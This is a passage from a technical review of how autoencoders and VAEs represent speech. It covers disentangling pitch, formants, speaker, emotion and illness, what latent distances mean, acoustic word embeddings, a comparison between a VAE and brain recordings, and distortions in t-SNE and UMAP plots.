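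Janse van Rensburg and colleagues also changed these dimensions and measured the resulting speech. Changing the speaker dimension moved average pitch between about 100 and 250 hertz, and large shifts changed the perceived gender of the voice. Changing the content dimension moved pitch between 100 and 300 hertz without changing perceived gender. Jacquelin and colleagues had hoped for this kind of separate control in VAEs. However, the split into fixed and changing parts makes two pitch dimensions likely from the start, and the method requires speaker identities. Formants were harder to find, since no content dimension had an R² above 0.285 for any of them.

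Results for codecs are mixed. *Investigating Disentanglement in a Phoneme-level Speech Codec for Prosody Modeling* (2024) applied PCA to a codec's codes, without using synthetic speech, and found that two directions held 96 per cent of the variance. Moving along one raised the pitch of the output while its energy stayed roughly constant, and moving along the other raised the energy while the pitch stayed roughly constant. For general-purpose codecs, however, Sadok and colleagues found in 2025 that the codes were hardly ordered by pitch. The codes still contained pitch information, since a network trained on whole sequences of them could estimate pitch, with errors about 1.4 to 1.5 times those of a similar network that used spectrograms.

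Other researchers build the desired structure into the model. In *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations*, Ziogas, Al Shehhi and colleagues (2026) split each recording into frequency components and gave each component its own latent subspace. The subspaces matched single factors only when the factors occupied different frequency bands. Splitting by frequency might suit formants, but it would not isolate pitch, because the harmonics of a voice extend across the whole spectrum.

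*Self-Supervised Source-Filter Model of Speech Production* (2026) describes SoFilNet, a network designed so that its internal values are f0, the formants and other source and filter settings. Since one of these values is the pitch, there is no need to search for a pitch subspace. The network learns by reconstructing speech and matching pitch estimates from a standard signal-processing method, without human annotations of pitch or formants. On the VTR-FORMANTS data set, its average formant error was the lowest of the methods the paper reports, including some trained with formant labels.

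## Separating speaker, content, emotion and illness in recorded speech

A synthesizer can change pitch or a formant alone, but in recorded speech, differences in speaker, content, emotion and illness each change several acoustic properties at once. To separate these causes without labels, a model needs some other difference between them. One difference that occurs naturally in speech is how long each cause lasts.

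### Sorting factors by time scale

The speaker stays the same throughout a sentence, while the phoneme changes about ten times a second. The VAE of Sadok and colleagues could not use this difference because it processed each frame separately. Hsu, Zhang and Glass (2017) built the difference into their factorized hierarchical VAE (FHVAE), described in *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled and Interpretable Representations from Sequential Data*. They observed that pitch and volume vary less within a sentence than between sentences, whereas phonetic content varies about as much within a sentence as between sentences.

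The FHVAE cuts each sentence into segments of 200 milliseconds, roughly a syllable, and gives each segment two latent vectors, z₁ and z₂. Their priors differ:

z₁ ~ N(0, σ₁²I), z₂ ~ N(μ₂, σ₂²I), μ₂ ~ N(0, σ_μ²I).

The prior for z₁ is the same for every segment, while the prior for z₂ is centred on a vector μ₂ shared by all segments of one sentence. The decoder rebuilds each segment from z₁ and z₂.

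As a made-up example, suppose that σ₁ and σ_μ are 1, σ₂ is 0.5, and a sentence has 15 segments. A value at distance d from the centre of its prior adds d²/2σ² nats to the penalty. If a property of the voice has the value 2 throughout the sentence, encoding it in z₁ adds 2 nats per segment, or 30 in total. Encoding it in z₂ adds only 2 nats in total, for moving μ₂ to 2. A property that jumps between −1 and 1 from segment to segment adds 7.5 nats in z₁ but 30 in z₂. The penalty is therefore lower when z₂ encodes lasting properties and z₁ encodes changing ones.

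Training could still set μ₂ to zero for every sentence, and z₂ would then have no special role. To prevent this, Hsu and colleagues added a term, weighted by α, that rewards the encoder when z₂ identifies which training sentence a segment came from.

The FHVAE needs no speaker or phoneme labels, but it uses information about which segments belong to the same sentence. It separates two groups of latent dimensions, not single factors. Rotating z₂ and μ₂ together leaves their priors unchanged, so the priors do not fix the axes within z₂, and the same is true of z₁.

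### What the two latent vectors contained

Hsu and colleagues tested μ₂ by using it to decide whether two TIMIT recordings came from the same speaker. They measured the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. Guessing gives 50 per cent. With 16 dimensions, μ₂ had an EER of 5.1 per cent without the extra term and 2.4 per cent with α = 10. The best result with i-vectors, the usual method at the time, was 9.5 per cent.

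Averages of z₁ gave an error rate of 27.7 per cent in the α = 10 model. This is well below the 50 per cent expected by chance, so z₁ retained some information about the speaker, although Hsu and colleagues take the high error rate as confirmation that the model separated speaker from content.

They then trained speech recognisers on z₁. A recogniser trained only on men's speech got 32.8 per cent of women's phonemes wrong with ordinary spectral features and 26.2 per cent with z₁. Training on both sexes with spectral features reduced the error rate to 16.7 per cent, so z₁ closed about two fifths of the gap. The benefit was larger for noise. Recognisers trained only on clean recordings were tested on both clean and degraded ones. Their word error rate was 55.5 per cent with spectral features, 32.5 per cent with the latent vectors of an ordinary VAE and 24.4 per cent with z₁. With z₂ it was 72.5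 per cent, as expected if z₂ contains little information about the words.

Hsu and colleagues tested the decoder by swapping vectors between recordings. When they replaced z₂ in a man's sentence with z₂ from a woman's, the decoded spectrogram had the same words but a different voice. Replacing z₂ in a noisy recording with z₂ from a clean one removed the noise.

That second result also shows a limit of the method, which sorts properties by how fast they change, whatever their cause. As a result, z₂ mixes information about the speaker, the microphone and the background noise. *Scalable Factorized Hierarchical Variational Autoencoder Training* (2018) says speaker and channel share one set of latent variables, and *Unsupervised Adaptation with Interpretable Disentangled Representations for Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2018) uses z₂ for everything that is generally constant within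 an utterance. A mood that lasts for a whole sentence would also be encoded in z₂. Hsu and colleagues suggest adding further levels, such as one for each recording session, but this separates only factors that change at different rates.

### Speaker information that remains

Later methods also leave traces of one factor in the part meant for another. *Multi-Axis Speech Similarity via Factor-Partitioned Embeddings* (2026) reports that training against a speaker classifier can reduce this leakage for known speakers, but that some speaker information often reappears in stricter tests with new speakers.

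Torres, Roebel and Obin (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of Content Representations for Speech Synthesis*, measured speaker leakage by training a generator to produce speech from a content representation alone. The generator received no speaker label, so any trace of the original voice in its output had to come from the representation. The table gives results for several representations computed from HuBERT features. An equal error rate (EER) near 50 per cent means that the original speaker is unrecognisable. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 52.9 per cent of the time.

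| Representation | Speaker EER | Gender correct | Pitch correlation with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT features, unchanged | 1.3% | 98.7% | 0.94 |
| VQ-VAE, 256 codes | 15.7% | 99.2% | 0.87 |
| 256 clusters | 36.1% | 78.4% | 0.41 |
| Trained on transcripts, continuous | 8.6% | 99.0% | 0.83 |
| Trained on transcripts, 256 codes | 46.6% | 53.0% | 0.33 |

The VQ-VAE kept the speaker's gender and most of the pitch contour despite its narrow bottleneck. The VQ-VAE of Chorowski and colleagues had lost nearly all speaker information, but its decoder received a speaker label and its input was MFCCs. Training on transcripts did not remove the voice either, unless the representation also had little capacity. Reducing the continuous version from 256 dimensions to 8 raised its EER from 8.6 to 39.7 per cent, so discrete codes were not essential for removing speaker information. These figures can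 only underestimate the remaining information, because the generator may not use all of it. However, a generator three times as large gave similar results.

Models tend to separate only what their training requires them to. *Beyond Cross-Reconstruction* (2026) examines a codec with one part for speech and another for room acoustics. During training, the codec had to rebuild speech after the acoustic parts of different speakers were swapped, which kept speaker identity out of the acoustic part. No training task penalised room acoustics in the speech part, and probes found them there. Measures of output quality did not reveal the problem.

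### SynSpeech and its labelled factors

Leakage is easier to measure when every factor has a label. Brima, Krumnack and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Disentangled Speech Representations*, created SynSpeech, a set of 184,560 synthetic utterances. A language model wrote the sentences, and a voice-cloning program read them in the voices of speakers from an audiobook corpus, using up to four styles: default, friendly, sad and whispering.

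| Version | Speakers | Sentences | Styles | Utterances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 | 500 | 1 | 25,000 |
| Medium | 25 | 500 | 4 | 50,000 |
| Large | 249 | 110 | 4 | 109,560 |

Brima and colleagues tested only one model, RAVE, a VAE for audio that processes several frequency bands and uses a discriminator to make its output more realistic. They reduced its latent space to 16 dimensions, each a series of 256 values over time. For the medium version, they then trained simple classifiers on each dimension and on all of them together. In the scores below, 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect prediction.

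| Factor | Best dimension | Second best | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Speaking style | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Speaker identity | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.99 |

Brima and colleagues call the separation of gender and style promising and that of speaker identity difficult. The table supports this only for gender, the one factor with a clear best dimension. Style was spread over at least two dimensions, much like speaker identity. The mutual information gaps were below 0.03 for every factor, so by that measure no factor had a dimension of its own. Accuracy for speaker identity was also low in their other test partly because there were more options to choose from, since random guessing is right 4 per cent of the time among 25 speakers and about half the time between two genders.

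Even in this controlled dataset, speaker and gender are not independent, because each speaker has one gender. A latent dimension that encoded gender perfectly would also carry up to 1 of the 4.6 bits needed to identify one of 25 speakers.

### Speaker vectors from natural speech

Nobody has a complete list of the factors that make voices differ in natural recordings. *Investigating Speaker Embedding Disentanglement on Natural Read Speech* (Kuhlmann, Meise and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses as substitutes the ten acoustic measures, out of 62, that best distinguished 1,100 speakers. Average pitch ranked first, and the others included the first three formants, the amount of noise in the voice and the slope of the spectrum.

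The study trained VAEs with 128 latent dimensions to rebuild 256-dimensional speaker vectors, which a network had learned by recognising speakers. The EER in the table measures how well the rebuilt vectors still identify the speaker. The other two scores use the ten acoustic measures as the factors.

| β | Speaker EER | Completeness | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
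| 0.001 | 1.0% | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 3.6% | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 0.03 | 13.1% | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 31.5% | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Moderate penalties concentrated the acoustic measures in fewer dimensions but mixed more of them in each one. Stronger penalties also destroyed the information about the speaker. Penalising total correlation separately did not prevent this mixing of measures. In one such model, the first dimension encoded most of the information about both pitch and the formants, and the second encoded the slope measures.

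If pitch and formants both depend on the speaker's size, one would expect them to share a dimension. Kuhlmann and colleagues also cite the proof by Träuble and colleagues that a VAE cannot both fully match correlated data and separate the correlated factors. The low scores may therefore be due as much to the choice of the ten measures as to the VAE, which could have found other factors that nobody measured.

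### Splitting the signal by frequency

The variational decomposition autoencoder (DecVAE) of Ziogas and colleagues splits a recording into frequency components before encoding it, and gives each component its own latent subspace. The researchers choose the number of components. In the simplest version, an algorithm finds the peaks in the spectrum of each frame and places a filter around each peak. Another version uses the empirical wavelet transform, which also adapts its frequency bands to the signal.

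A single encoder then processes every component and also the original signal, which has a subspace of its own. The training loss has three terms:

L = L_recon + L_ortho + β L_prior.

L_recon and L_ortho compare embeddings, the vectors that the encoder computes just before the latent vectors. L_recon pulls each component's embedding towards that of the original signal, and L_ortho pushes the components' embeddings apart. L_prior is the usual KL penalty, applied to each component's subspace.

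The first two terms conflict because components that all match the original cannot differ from one another. Ziogas and colleagues proved that each component ends up with its own embedding dimensions, while the original becomes an even mixture of the components. For three components, the predicted divergence is 0.69 nats between any two components, the maximum possible, and 0.32 nats between each component and the original. When they ran the wavelet version on simulated vowels, they measured 0.61 to 0.69 nats between components for β up to 1.

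The DecVAE has no decoder, so it is not an autoencoder in the usual sense, and researchers cannot change a latent vector and listen to the result. Ziogas and colleagues instead swapped subspaces between recordings and checked how probes' predictions changed.

In the simulated vowels, the components matched factors because the simulation placed them in different bands. Vowel identity explained 76 per cent of the variance in F1 and 81 per cent in F2, but only 8 per cent in F3, which varied mainly with the speaker. Removing the subspace of the highest component therefore lowered speaker accuracy by 0.12 but vowel accuracy by only 0.02.

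In the TIMIT recordings, the highest band again carried the most information about the speaker. A linear probe for speaker identity scored 0.34 on that band's subspace, where 0 is chance, and no more than 0.14 on any other. But probing for phonemes scored only 0.07, even with the whole latent vector, so the division into a speaker band and vowel bands did not carry over to ordinary speech.

### From simulated to recorded speech

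The table compares DCI disentanglement on four datasets. Wav2vec2 is a predictive model trained on 960 hours of speech, and its features here have as many dimensions as the DecVAE's latent vector.

| Model | Simulated vowels | TIMIT | ALS recordings | Emotional speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecVAE (wavelet version) | 0.582 | 0.256 | 0.125 | 0.191 |
| β-VAE | 0.062 | 0.202 | 0.074 | 0.075 |
| FHVAE | 0.379 | 0.205 | 0.106 | 0.176 |
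| PCA | 0.230 | 0.229 | 0.130 | 0.109 |
| Wav2vec2, reduced by PCA | 0.383 | 0.464 | 0.208 | 0.297 |

The DecVAE scored nine times as high as the β-VAE on simulated vowels but only about a quarter higher on TIMIT, where PCA came close to both. Its lead on TIMIT is uncertain because its latent vector had 320 dimensions there and the β-VAE's had 64, and Ziogas and colleagues found that this score rises with the number of dimensions even for random vectors.

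Brima and colleagues argued that methods which fail on synthetic speech are unlikely to succeed on real speech. But the β-VAE and wav2vec2 both scored higher on TIMIT than on the simulated vowels, so results on simulated data do not reliably predict whether a method will score higher or lower on real speech.

The columns differ in the number of labelled factors as well as in realism, with two in each of the first two datasets and three in each of the last two. For the last two tests, the researchers first trained every model except PCA and wav2vec2 on simulated vowels. They then applied these models unchanged to the ALS recordings but trained them further on the emotional speech.

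The DecVAE did better on a robustness score, which measures how little the representation of one factor changes when the other factors change. On TIMIT it scored 0.88, compared with 0.67 for the β-VAE and 0.60 for the reduced wav2vec2 features, but this score can be high by chance.

### Disease stage and the identity of the patient

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control muscles and often makes speech slow and slurred. The ALS dataset contains vowels and syllables from 153 people, including healthy volunteers. In the first evaluation, classifiers trained on the DecVAE's latent vectors predicted the clinical stage with an accuracy of up to 0.86, while those using wav2vec2 features reached 0.94.

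Those tests used the same people for training and testing. When Ziogas and colleagues tested the classifiers on new people, accuracy for stage and for disease duration fell to between 0.27 and 0.34 with every method. Always choosing the most common class would have given 0.34. In the earlier tests, the classifiers had apparently identified the participants and reproduced the stages given for them in the training data.

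A better model could not have solved this problem from the same recordings alone. Suppose that the logarithm of a participant's average pitch is v + d, where v is the contribution of the person's voice and d is the effect of the disease at the participant's stage. Because each participant appears at only one stage, adding any constant to d for that stage and subtracting it from v for everyone at that stage would give exactly the same recordings. Separating v from d requires a further assumption, such as that the groups' average voices would have been similar without the disease, and enough participants to estimate those averages.

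With new speakers, phoneme accuracy was 0.51 to 0.53 for the DecVAE and 0.73 to 0.76 for the FHVAE, even though the DecVAE had the higher disentanglement score.

### Factors that act through one another

Emotion can vary within a single speaker's recordings. The emotional dataset contains 5,531 utterances by ten actors, labelled angry, happy, neutral or sad. The DecVAE's latent vectors predicted the speaker well but predicted emotion with an accuracy of only 0.43 to 0.46, compared with 0.46 to 0.58 for the other methods, including the β-VAE. Splitting the spectrum does not isolate emotion because emotion has no frequency band of its own.

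Emotion has no acoustic property of its own either. Brima and colleagues note that gender, age, health and emotional state can all affect pitch. If anger raises a speaker's pitch, a latent dimension for pitch will also help predict anger, and moving a latent vector towards "angry" should change the pitch of the decoded speech. A disentanglement score computed with labels for both pitch and emotion would be lower as a result, even though the model has represented the relationship correctly.

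The choice of ground truth therefore depends on what a researcher wants to control. A speech engineer might use pitch, loudness and timing as the factors and treat anger as a pattern across all three. A psychologist might use emotion as the factor and treat the acoustic properties as its effects. Both descriptions are valid, but no set of latent dimensions can represent emotion and pitch fully independently.

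Words and pitch also share information. Torres and colleagues generated speech from only the most likely phoneme in each 20-millisecond frame, and its pitch contour still had a correlation of 0.26 with the original. They conclude that the correlation cannot reach zero, because what someone says constrains the melody of the sentence. Some pitch information in a content representation is therefore not necessarily leakage.

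In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) also argue that subspaces cannot fully separate concepts that are themselves entangled. They measure how well a probe can predict a concept from its subspace, how much information about that concept remains outside, and how much information the subspace contains about other concepts. In HuBERT, they found that a subspace could contain the phoneme information but little about the speaker. Speaker information was also largely separate from phonemes, but no compact subspace contained all of it for new speakers.

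A fairer test for overlapping factors is whether a model still works when their usual relationship changes. Ziogas and colleagues tried this with artificial signals in which two factors had a correlation of 0.77. Classifiers using the DecVAE's latent vectors identified one factor with an accuracy of 0.91 when the test signals had the same correlation, but only 0.64 when the factors were independent. Researchers studying emotion can get comparable recordings by having actors read the same sentence in several moods, but those studying ALS would have to record the same patients over several years, during which their voices would also age.

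## Whether distances between latent points measure similarity

Many researchers who use autoencoders treat the distance between two latent vectors as the dissimilarity of the two sounds, and never look for latent dimensions that match factors. An engineer might search recordings for a word by looking for nearby vectors, and a neuroscientist might compare distances between voices with differences in brain activity. Neither needs interpretable axes, and rotating the axes leaves every distance unchanged. But a decoder can also undo transformations that do change distances, such as stretching the latent space unevenly.

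### Stretching an axis without changing the output

Suppose a plain autoencoder has one latent dimension, z, and its decoder produces a vowel with a pitch of 100 + 50z hertz. Recordings A, B and C have latent values of 0, 1 and 2, so their pitches are 100, 150 and 200 hertz, and B lies halfway between the others. A second autoencoder could use w = z³ instead, with a decoder that takes the cube root first. It would produce the same vowels with the same reconstruction error, but the latent values would be 0, 1 and 8, so B would be seven times as far from C as from A.

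The fixed prior of a VAE rules out this change, because the cube of a Gaussian variable isn't Gaussian. With two or more dimensions, however, the prior still allows distances to change. For example, turning each point around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin leaves a round Gaussian distribution unchanged. If points at distance 1 stay in place and points at distance 2 turn by 90 degrees, then (1, 0) and (2, 0), which were 1 apart, become (1, 0) and (0, 2), which are 2.24 apart. The decoder can reverse this turn, just as it can reverse a simple rotation of the axes.

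### Measuring distance through the decoder

Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, proposed measuring a path through latent space by how much the decoded output changes along it. They point out that ordinary latent distances have no physical units and depend on details of the network. If J is the decoder's Jacobian, a small latent step dz changes the output by J dz, so a path γ(t) has the length

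∫ ‖J γ′(t)‖ dt.

The shortest path between two points is called a geodesic, and its length is the distance between them. The matrix JᵀJ, which gives the squared length of each small step, is called the pull-back metric because it brings the output space's measure of distance back into the latent space.

In the pitch example, if we measure output in hertz, the paths from A to B and from B to C are each 50 hertz long, in both z and w. Stretching part of the axis makes the latent step longer, but it reduces the change in the decoder's output per unit of latent distance by the same factor.

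The path length can give a different result from a direct comparison of two outputs. A change in pitch moves the harmonics in a detailed spectrum, so a direct comparison may find a voice at 100 hertz about as different from one at 130 hertz as from one at 170 hertz. The path length adds up the small changes along the way, so it is greater for the larger change in pitch.

The decoder of a VAE can also output a standard deviation, its uncertainty about each output value. Arvanitidis and colleagues showed that the expected metric is then

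J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ,

where J_μ and J_σ are the Jacobians of the mean and the standard deviation. The second term makes paths longer where the uncertainty changes quickly. If uncertainty rises away from the data, the shortest paths stay close to the data. But ordinary networks estimate uncertainty poorly where they have no training examples, so the researchers added a network whose uncertainty grows with distance from the encoded data.

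They tested the distances on handwritten digits with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of several cluster centres. On three sets of three digits each, the clusters matched the digits with F-scores of 78, 78 and 65 per cent under ordinary distances and 94, 90 and 81 per cent under the new ones. Ordinary distances did poorly because the latent points formed a roughly Gaussian cloud with few visible gaps. Some of the improvement probably comes from the added network, which lengthens paths that cross the sparse regions between digits. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of the decoder's mean.

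### When these distances are identifiable

Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, proved that geodesic distances are identifiable even when the latent axes are not. If two models with decoders f_a and f_b generate the same data distribution, each latent point z in the first has a counterpart f_b⁻¹(f_a(z)) in the second that decodes to the same output. A path in one latent space and its counterpart in the other therefore trace the same outputs and have the same length. The same argument applies to angles and volumes.

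The theorem requires a smooth decoder and a closed, bounded latent space, which is a technical condition. It also has three more substantial conditions:

- Different latent points always give different outputs.
- Every small latent step changes the output, whatever its direction.
- The decoders of the two models can produce the same set of outputs.

An ordinary VAE may violate the condition that different latent points give different outputs, because two distant points can decode to the same sound. Syrota and colleagues also proved that straight-line distances are identifiable only if the outputs form a surface without curvature.

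They then trained 30 models from different random seeds on each of two image datasets and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in every model. They used a decoder that meets all the conditions for the dataset of handwritten digits, and an ordinary VAE with 64 latent dimensions for the dataset of celebrity photographs. On both datasets, geodesic distances varied less between models, relative to their average size, than straight-line distances did. The result on photographs is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it because it doesn't cover the VAE.

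A stable distance isn't necessarily meaningful. Syrota and colleagues note that setting the distance between any two different points to 1 would make it identifiable but useless. The quality of a pull-back distance depends on the chosen measure of change in the output, and *Latent Space Cartography* (2019) points out that this choice isn't obvious for images. For speech, squared differences between power spectra would place a loud and a quiet recording of the same word far apart, while taking logarithms of the spectra first would reduce the effect of loudness. Geodesics also take a lot of computation, because each one requires its own numerical search.

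### Word embeddings in six languages

Most speech studies use simpler distances and test them against known properties of the recordings. Matusevych, Kamper and Goldwater (2020), in *Analyzing autoencoder-based acoustic word embeddings*, did this for spoken words. An acoustic word embedding is a fixed-length vector that represents one recording of a word, however long it is.

Their network was a correspondence autoencoder. It first learned to reconstruct its input, like any autoencoder, then learned to encode one recording of a word and produce a different recording of the same word. The second step discourages the network from encoding the speaker's voice, but requires knowing which recordings contain the same word. The researchers trained one network each for Spanish, Hausa, Croatian, Swedish, Turkish and Mandarin, with MFCCs as input and 130 latent dimensions. As a baseline, they joined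 ten evenly spaced frames of each recording into a 130-dimensional vector.

Matusevych and colleagues compared the cosine distance between words (1 minus the cosine similarity) with the number of sounds one must insert, delete or replace to turn one word into the other. Distance grew with this phonetic difference in all six languages. It also grew in the baseline, so the input accounts for part of the pattern, but the network brought phonetically similar words closer together. The researchers show the trend in a graph and give no correlation coefficient.

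They do give figures for other properties. A linear regression on the vectors predicted a word's duration with an R² of 0.85 to 0.91, depending on the language (correlations of 0.92 to 0.95). For the number of sounds in the word, R² was 0.71 to 0.84 (correlations of 0.84 to 0.92). These results overlap because words with more sounds usually take longer to say. A classifier using the vectors also identified the speaker more accurately than always guessing the most common one, but less accurately than a classifier using the baseline vectors.

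Regression shows that the vectors contain information about duration, but not that duration affects the distances between them. An ABX test checked this using three recordings of the same word, A, B and X. A had a similar duration to X but a different speaker, while B had the same speaker but a clearly different duration. The vector for X tended to be closer to A's than to B's, so the difference in duration affected distance more than the difference in speaker did.

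A single distance therefore combines several kinds of difference. If sounds, duration and speaker had perpendicular subspaces, as pitch and formants nearly do in one speech VAE, the squared straight-line distance would be a sum:

d² = d²_sounds + d²_duration + d²_speaker.

Suppose duration, speaker and speech sounds occupy perpendicular subspaces, and two recordings of "cat" differ by 4 units in duration and 3 in speaker, so the distance between them is 5. If a recording of "cap" differs from the first "cat" by 2 units in its sounds and matches it in everything else, the distance is only 2, and the nearest neighbour of that "cat" is a different word. Because the subspaces are perpendicular, a researcher could remove duration and speaker before measuring distance.

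The distance between two words also depended on where in the word they differed. "Take" differs from "cake" in its first sound and from "tape" in its last. In most of the languages, words that differed in their first sound were further apart than words that differed in a later one. Matusevych and colleagues compare this with evidence that people give extra weight to the beginnings of words. The baseline showed a weaker version of the same bias, so the network strengthened a pattern already present in the recordings.

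### How closely distance follows phonology

Correlations between distance and phonological difference have been reported for related networks, but not for autoencoders. In *Do Acoustic Word Embeddings Capture Phonological Similarity?*, Abdullah, Mosbach and colleagues (2021) trained supervised networks on German and Czech words. They used a finer measure of phonological difference that gives less weight to replacing a sound with a similar one. For example, the German word "sicher" is two replacements away from both "Becher" and "sitzt", but the weighted difference is 0.26 for "Becher" and 0.80 for "sitzt".

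For each word, they ranked all the other recordings by cosine similarity and by phonological difference, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. They also used mean average precision, which is at most 1, to measure how reliably a search for a word ranked other recordings of the same word first. The table gives the results for recurrent networks, which process a word frame by frame.

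| Training task | German: search | τ | Czech: search | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect short sequences of sounds | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Transcribe the word | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Separate the word from random other words | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Separate the word from its nearest rivals | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.08 |

Even the highest correlation, 0.24, means that only about 62 per cent of pairs have the same order in both rankings, ignoring ties. The networks that were best at finding a word had the lowest correlations, so a latent space can be excellent for recognising words even when its distances are a poor measure of how similar they sound. A likely reason is that training pushed apart the words that were hardest to tell apart, often ones that sound alike.

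Abdullah and Klakow (2023), in *Analyzing the Representational Geometry of Acoustic Word Embeddings*, found that the training task also affects how similar embeddings are overall. They compared plain autoencoders, correspondence autoencoders and supervised networks on English words. Networks trained to separate words gave different words an average cosine similarity of about 0, while an untrained convolutional network gave almost every pair a similarity near 1. A similarity of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean the same thing in every model. In every model, a few directions held most of the variance and so had a large influence on distances.

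### A voice VAE and the auditory cortex

Neuroscientists can compare latent distances with the brain's responses to the same sounds. In *Reconstructing voice identity from noninvasive auditory cortex recordings*, Lamothe, Thoret and colleagues (2026) trained a VAE with 128 latent dimensions on 182,000 quarter-second voice samples. They then played each of three volunteers up to about 12,000 other samples during more than ten hours of functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They focused on the primary auditory cortex and on the temporal voice areas, which respond more strongly to voices than to other sounds.

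Their baseline was a linear autoencoder with the same number of latent dimensions and the same training data. They averaged each speaker's latent vectors and used linear regression to predict the brain's response from these averages. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured responses for speakers left out of the regression.

| Brain region | VAE | Linear autoencoder |
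|---|---|---|
| Primary auditory cortex | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Posterior voice area | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Middle voice area | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Anterior voice area | 0.06 | 0.09 |

All the correlations are small, and the linear autoencoder did as well as the VAE or better. But regression can give each latent direction its own weight, so these results don't show whether distances between latent points measure similarity.

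Representational similarity analysis tests distances. For every pair of speakers, Lamothe and colleagues computed how much the brain's responses differed and how much the latent vectors differed, then correlated the two sets of differences. About 135 speakers give roughly 9,000 pairs. They used a rank correlation, which doesn't change if all distances are stretched equally but can change if the stretching is uneven.

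Three volunteers, four regions and two hemispheres give 24 tests for each model, of which about one would be significant by chance at the 5 per cent level. The VAE had a significant correlation in five tests and the linear autoencoder in one. Four of the VAE's five came from the same volunteer, and one volunteer had none. Lamothe and colleagues conclude that the VAE better matches the geometry of voice identity in the voice areas, but the evidence for this comes mainly from one person.

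One of the journal's reviewers objected that pitch or another simple acoustic property might explain the match. The second principal component of the VAE's latent vectors separated men from women and appeared to follow pitch. If both the brain's responses and the latent vectors vary with pitch, speakers with very different pitches will be far apart in both, even if the responses and vectors have nothing else in common.

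The standard check is to measure the pitch differences between speakers as well and compute a partial correlation,

(r_mb − r_mp r_bp) / √((1 − r_mp²)(1 − r_bp²)),

where m stands for the model's distances, b for the brain's and p for pitch differences. Suppose that the model's distances correlate with pitch differences at 0.6 and the brain's do so at 0.2. A correlation of 0.12 between model and brain would then leave a partial correlation of zero.

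Lamothe and colleagues replied that they could not run such a test because they could not extract reliable pitch values from thousands of very short samples, many of them noisy consonants. They agreed that the component could well follow pitch, but argued that this would still be relevant because pitch is a major difference between speakers. This is a fair defence of the claim that the latent space captures information about voices, but it doesn't show that the match requires a VAE, since a single measurement of pitch might produce it too.

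### Neighbourhoods, straight lines and clusters

If the decoder is smooth, latent points that are close enough together decode to similar outputs, and this remains true after any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. However, how close they must be varies across the space, and stretching the space can change which of a point's neighbours is nearest. Similar sounds can also have distant latent vectors if the decoder gives the same output in two places.

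A straight line between two points decodes to a gradual change, but the midpoint depends on the coordinates. In the pitch example, the midpoint between A and C is 150 hertz in z, but in w it is 4, which decodes to about 179 hertz. Straight lines still often work well. Lamothe and colleagues found that a line between two voices gave intermediate voices. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) offers a reason. The outputs of VAEs trained on faces and house numbers formed surfaces with little curvature, so straight latent lines were close to the shortest paths, called geodesics. Syrota and colleagues found that straight lines and geodesics between faces produced very similar images, although straight-line distances varied more than geodesic distances from one trained model to another.

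Clusters can also depend on the coordinates. If points are spread evenly along a line, stretching the middle leaves a dense group at each end and few points between them. Compressing an empty gap can make two groups look like one. Retraining is a useful check, since a cluster that appears in every model is less likely to be an accident of one latent space. In one example from Syrota and colleagues, two models trained on the gene activity of cells produced similar clusters, but the distances between the clusters differed from one model to the other, so cluster membership was more reliable than those distances.

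### What two-dimensional plots can distort

People usually look for clusters by reducing the latent vectors to two dimensions and plotting them. Two common methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed mainly to keep neighbouring points together. They cannot preserve all distances, because eleven points can be equally far from one another in ten dimensions, but only three can in two dimensions.

For each point, t-SNE turns distances into probabilities of being a neighbour, using a Gaussian curve centred on that point. It adjusts the width of each curve so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. It then arranges the points on the page to minimise

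Σ p_ij ln(p_ij / q_ij),

where p_ij is the neighbour probability for points i and j in the latent space and q_ij is the corresponding probability on the page. Placing true neighbours far apart adds a lot to this sum, but placing distant points too close together adds little. UMAP links each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, adjusts for the local spacing of the points, and then pulls linked points together while pushing others apart.

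Both methods can create false clusters. When they use few neighbours per point, chance irregularities in an evenly spread cloud can turn into separate islands. They can also hide real clusters. If a group has ten members and the perplexity is 50, most of each member's neighbours must come from outside the group, so the group may merge with a larger one. Because both methods adapt to local spacing, a tight cluster and a loose one can look equally large, and the gaps between islands give little information about the distances between groups.

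Biologists disagree about how much to trust such plots. Syrota and colleagues cite Chari and Pachter (2023), who dispute their use for single-cell data, and Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), who defend it. A researcher can reduce the risk by repeating the plot with other settings and random seeds, and by testing any cluster in the full latent space. Abdullah and Klakow show a UMAP plot in which recordings of the same word form groups, but they also measured, in all 512 dimensions, how much closer such recordings are to one another than to other words. Across their models, this measure correlated at 0.90 with the accuracy of word search on new recordings. Testing in the full space removes the distortions of the plot but not those of the latent coordinates, because the test uses latent distances, as t-SNE and UMAP do.

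## Animal calls and music, where the factors are not known in advance

Tests on speech compare latent vectors with pitch, formants and phonemes because phoneticians already know that these matter. For most animals, nobody knows which features matter. Biologists usually choose acoustic measurements, such as duration, average frequency and bandwidth, and compute them for every call. The animals may respond to something these measurements leave out, and the method can't show whether anything is missing. A VAE trained on the calls themselves might find it.

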